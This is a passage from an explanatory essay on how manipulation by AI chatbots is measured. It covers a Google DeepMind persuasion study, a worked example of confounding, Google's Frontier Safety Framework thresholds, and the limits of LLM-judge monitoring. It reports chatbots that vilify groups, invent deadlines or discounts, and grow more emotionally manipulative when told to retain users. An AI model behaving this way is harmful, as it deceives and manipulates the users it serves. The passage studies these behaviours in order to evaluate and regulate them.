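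Even there, the study could have missed a modest effect. The gap between 46% and 49% changing sides is consistent with no true difference, but also with one of about nine points. The two chatbots' instructions also differed in more than the use of techniques, since the goal-only chatbot was told not to deceive. The study does rule out, at least for policy, that tripling the number of techniques comes close to tripling the effect.

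### Why a technique can look weaker than it is

Akbulut and colleagues also examined which techniques in the policy conversations were associated with changes in people's positions. People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, but more likely to do so when it vilified other groups or cast doubt on people's surroundings.

It would be a mistake to conclude that fear and guilt backfire. The researchers decided at random which chatbot each person met, but the chatbot decided when to use each technique, and it may have saved fear for people who were resisting. An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose an appeal to fear makes everyone 10 percentage points more likely to change their mind, and the chatbot uses it mostly on resistant users:

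| Users | Changed their mind after an appeal to fear | Changed their mind without one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 receptive users | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| 100 resistant users | 18 of 60 (30%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All users | 27 of 70 (39%) | 80 of 130 (62%) |

Appeals to fear make persuasion more likely in both groups, but in the combined figures they appear to make it much less likely, because the people who heard them were harder to persuade. A technique can also look more effective than it is. For example, a chatbot might criticise the media mainly to people who have already said they distrust it, and those people might have been easy to persuade anyway. The researchers also tested many combinations of technique and outcome without adjusting for the number of tests, so a few of the links may be due to chance.

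To measure a technique's effect, an experimenter has to control who is exposed to it, as De Freitas and colleagues did when they tested chatbot replies to users who said goodbye. An equivalent study of the renewal chatbot would show a randomly chosen half of customers a false deadline at a fixed point in the conversation.

As it stands, the Google DeepMind result is a reason not to use technique counts to predict whether decisions changed. A regulator applying the transactional-decision test could not infer from a high count that consumers had chosen differently. The result does not affect whether the techniques are manipulative, because a chatbot that lies to a customer about a deadline has lied even if the customer ignores the deadline.

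### Thresholds for releasing a model

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in May 2024, contains its commitments to test models for dangerous abilities before release. A version published in September 2025 added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models with manipulative abilities that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The threshold is therefore based on efficacy, or how much change a model could produce.

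Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appeared in April 2026 and was still the newest version listed on the company's page *The Frontier Safety Framework* in July. Google tests a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It sets an "alert threshold" meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level, and examines any model that crosses the threshold more closely. Google can still release a model that reaches the critical level if it judges that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk enough. Google also considers what other public models can already do. If a rival's model is equally manipulative and has few safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk.

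The framework treats manipulation as a form of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. It lists a model's propensities among the evidence for a release decision when the risk comes from misaligned models, but not when it comes from misuse. This is sensible for fraud, because a fraudster will tell the model to manipulate people, so it doesn't matter how often the model does so unasked. But propensity does matter when a chatbot starts inventing discounts because its owner asked it to reduce cancellations, although harm to a single company's customers would fall far short of the large-scale harm that the framework addresses.

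The manipulation results Google published with Gemini 3 Pro followed the same approach, using the method of Akbulut and colleagues, who added the propensity figures only in their later paper. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of the framework's four main risk areas. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the manipulation threshold exploratory.

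A threshold based on efficacy depends heavily on the baseline. Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome after talking to the chatbot with the odds after reading the cards. For hardened views, the chatbot told to use manipulative techniques had an odds ratio of 4.76 in finance, 1.46 in policy and 1.04 in health. The share of people whose views hardened after talking to it followed the opposite order, from lowest in finance (49%) to highest in health (59%). The rankings differ because the cards hardened far fewer people's views in finance than in health. If Google set an alert at an odds ratio of 3, a change in the wording of the cards could determine whether a model crossed it.

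Results also differed between at least two of the three countries on every outcome in every subject, and India usually differed from the other two. A model might therefore stay below a threshold with British volunteers but cross it with Indian ones.

A threshold based on how often a model uses manipulative techniques would not require knowing what the user would otherwise have done, and it would be easy to apply to each new version of a model. A developer could promise that its model will use false urgency in fewer than 1% of replies when a business asks it to retain customers. An LLM judge with a 5% false-alarm rate could not verify that promise on its own, because it would flag about 5% of replies even from a model that never used false urgency. People would have to check the flagged replies against the facts about each offer.

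The promise would also have to specify the chatbot's instructions. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to prioritize a particular outcome, such as steering the user to one option or prolonging the conversation, it became more emotionally manipulative and the simulated users resisted it less. The same change barely affected how well they resisted GPT-5.4. A test under neutral instructions could miss this difference between the models, and a company that wants to keep its subscribers is unlikely to give its chatbot neutral instructions.
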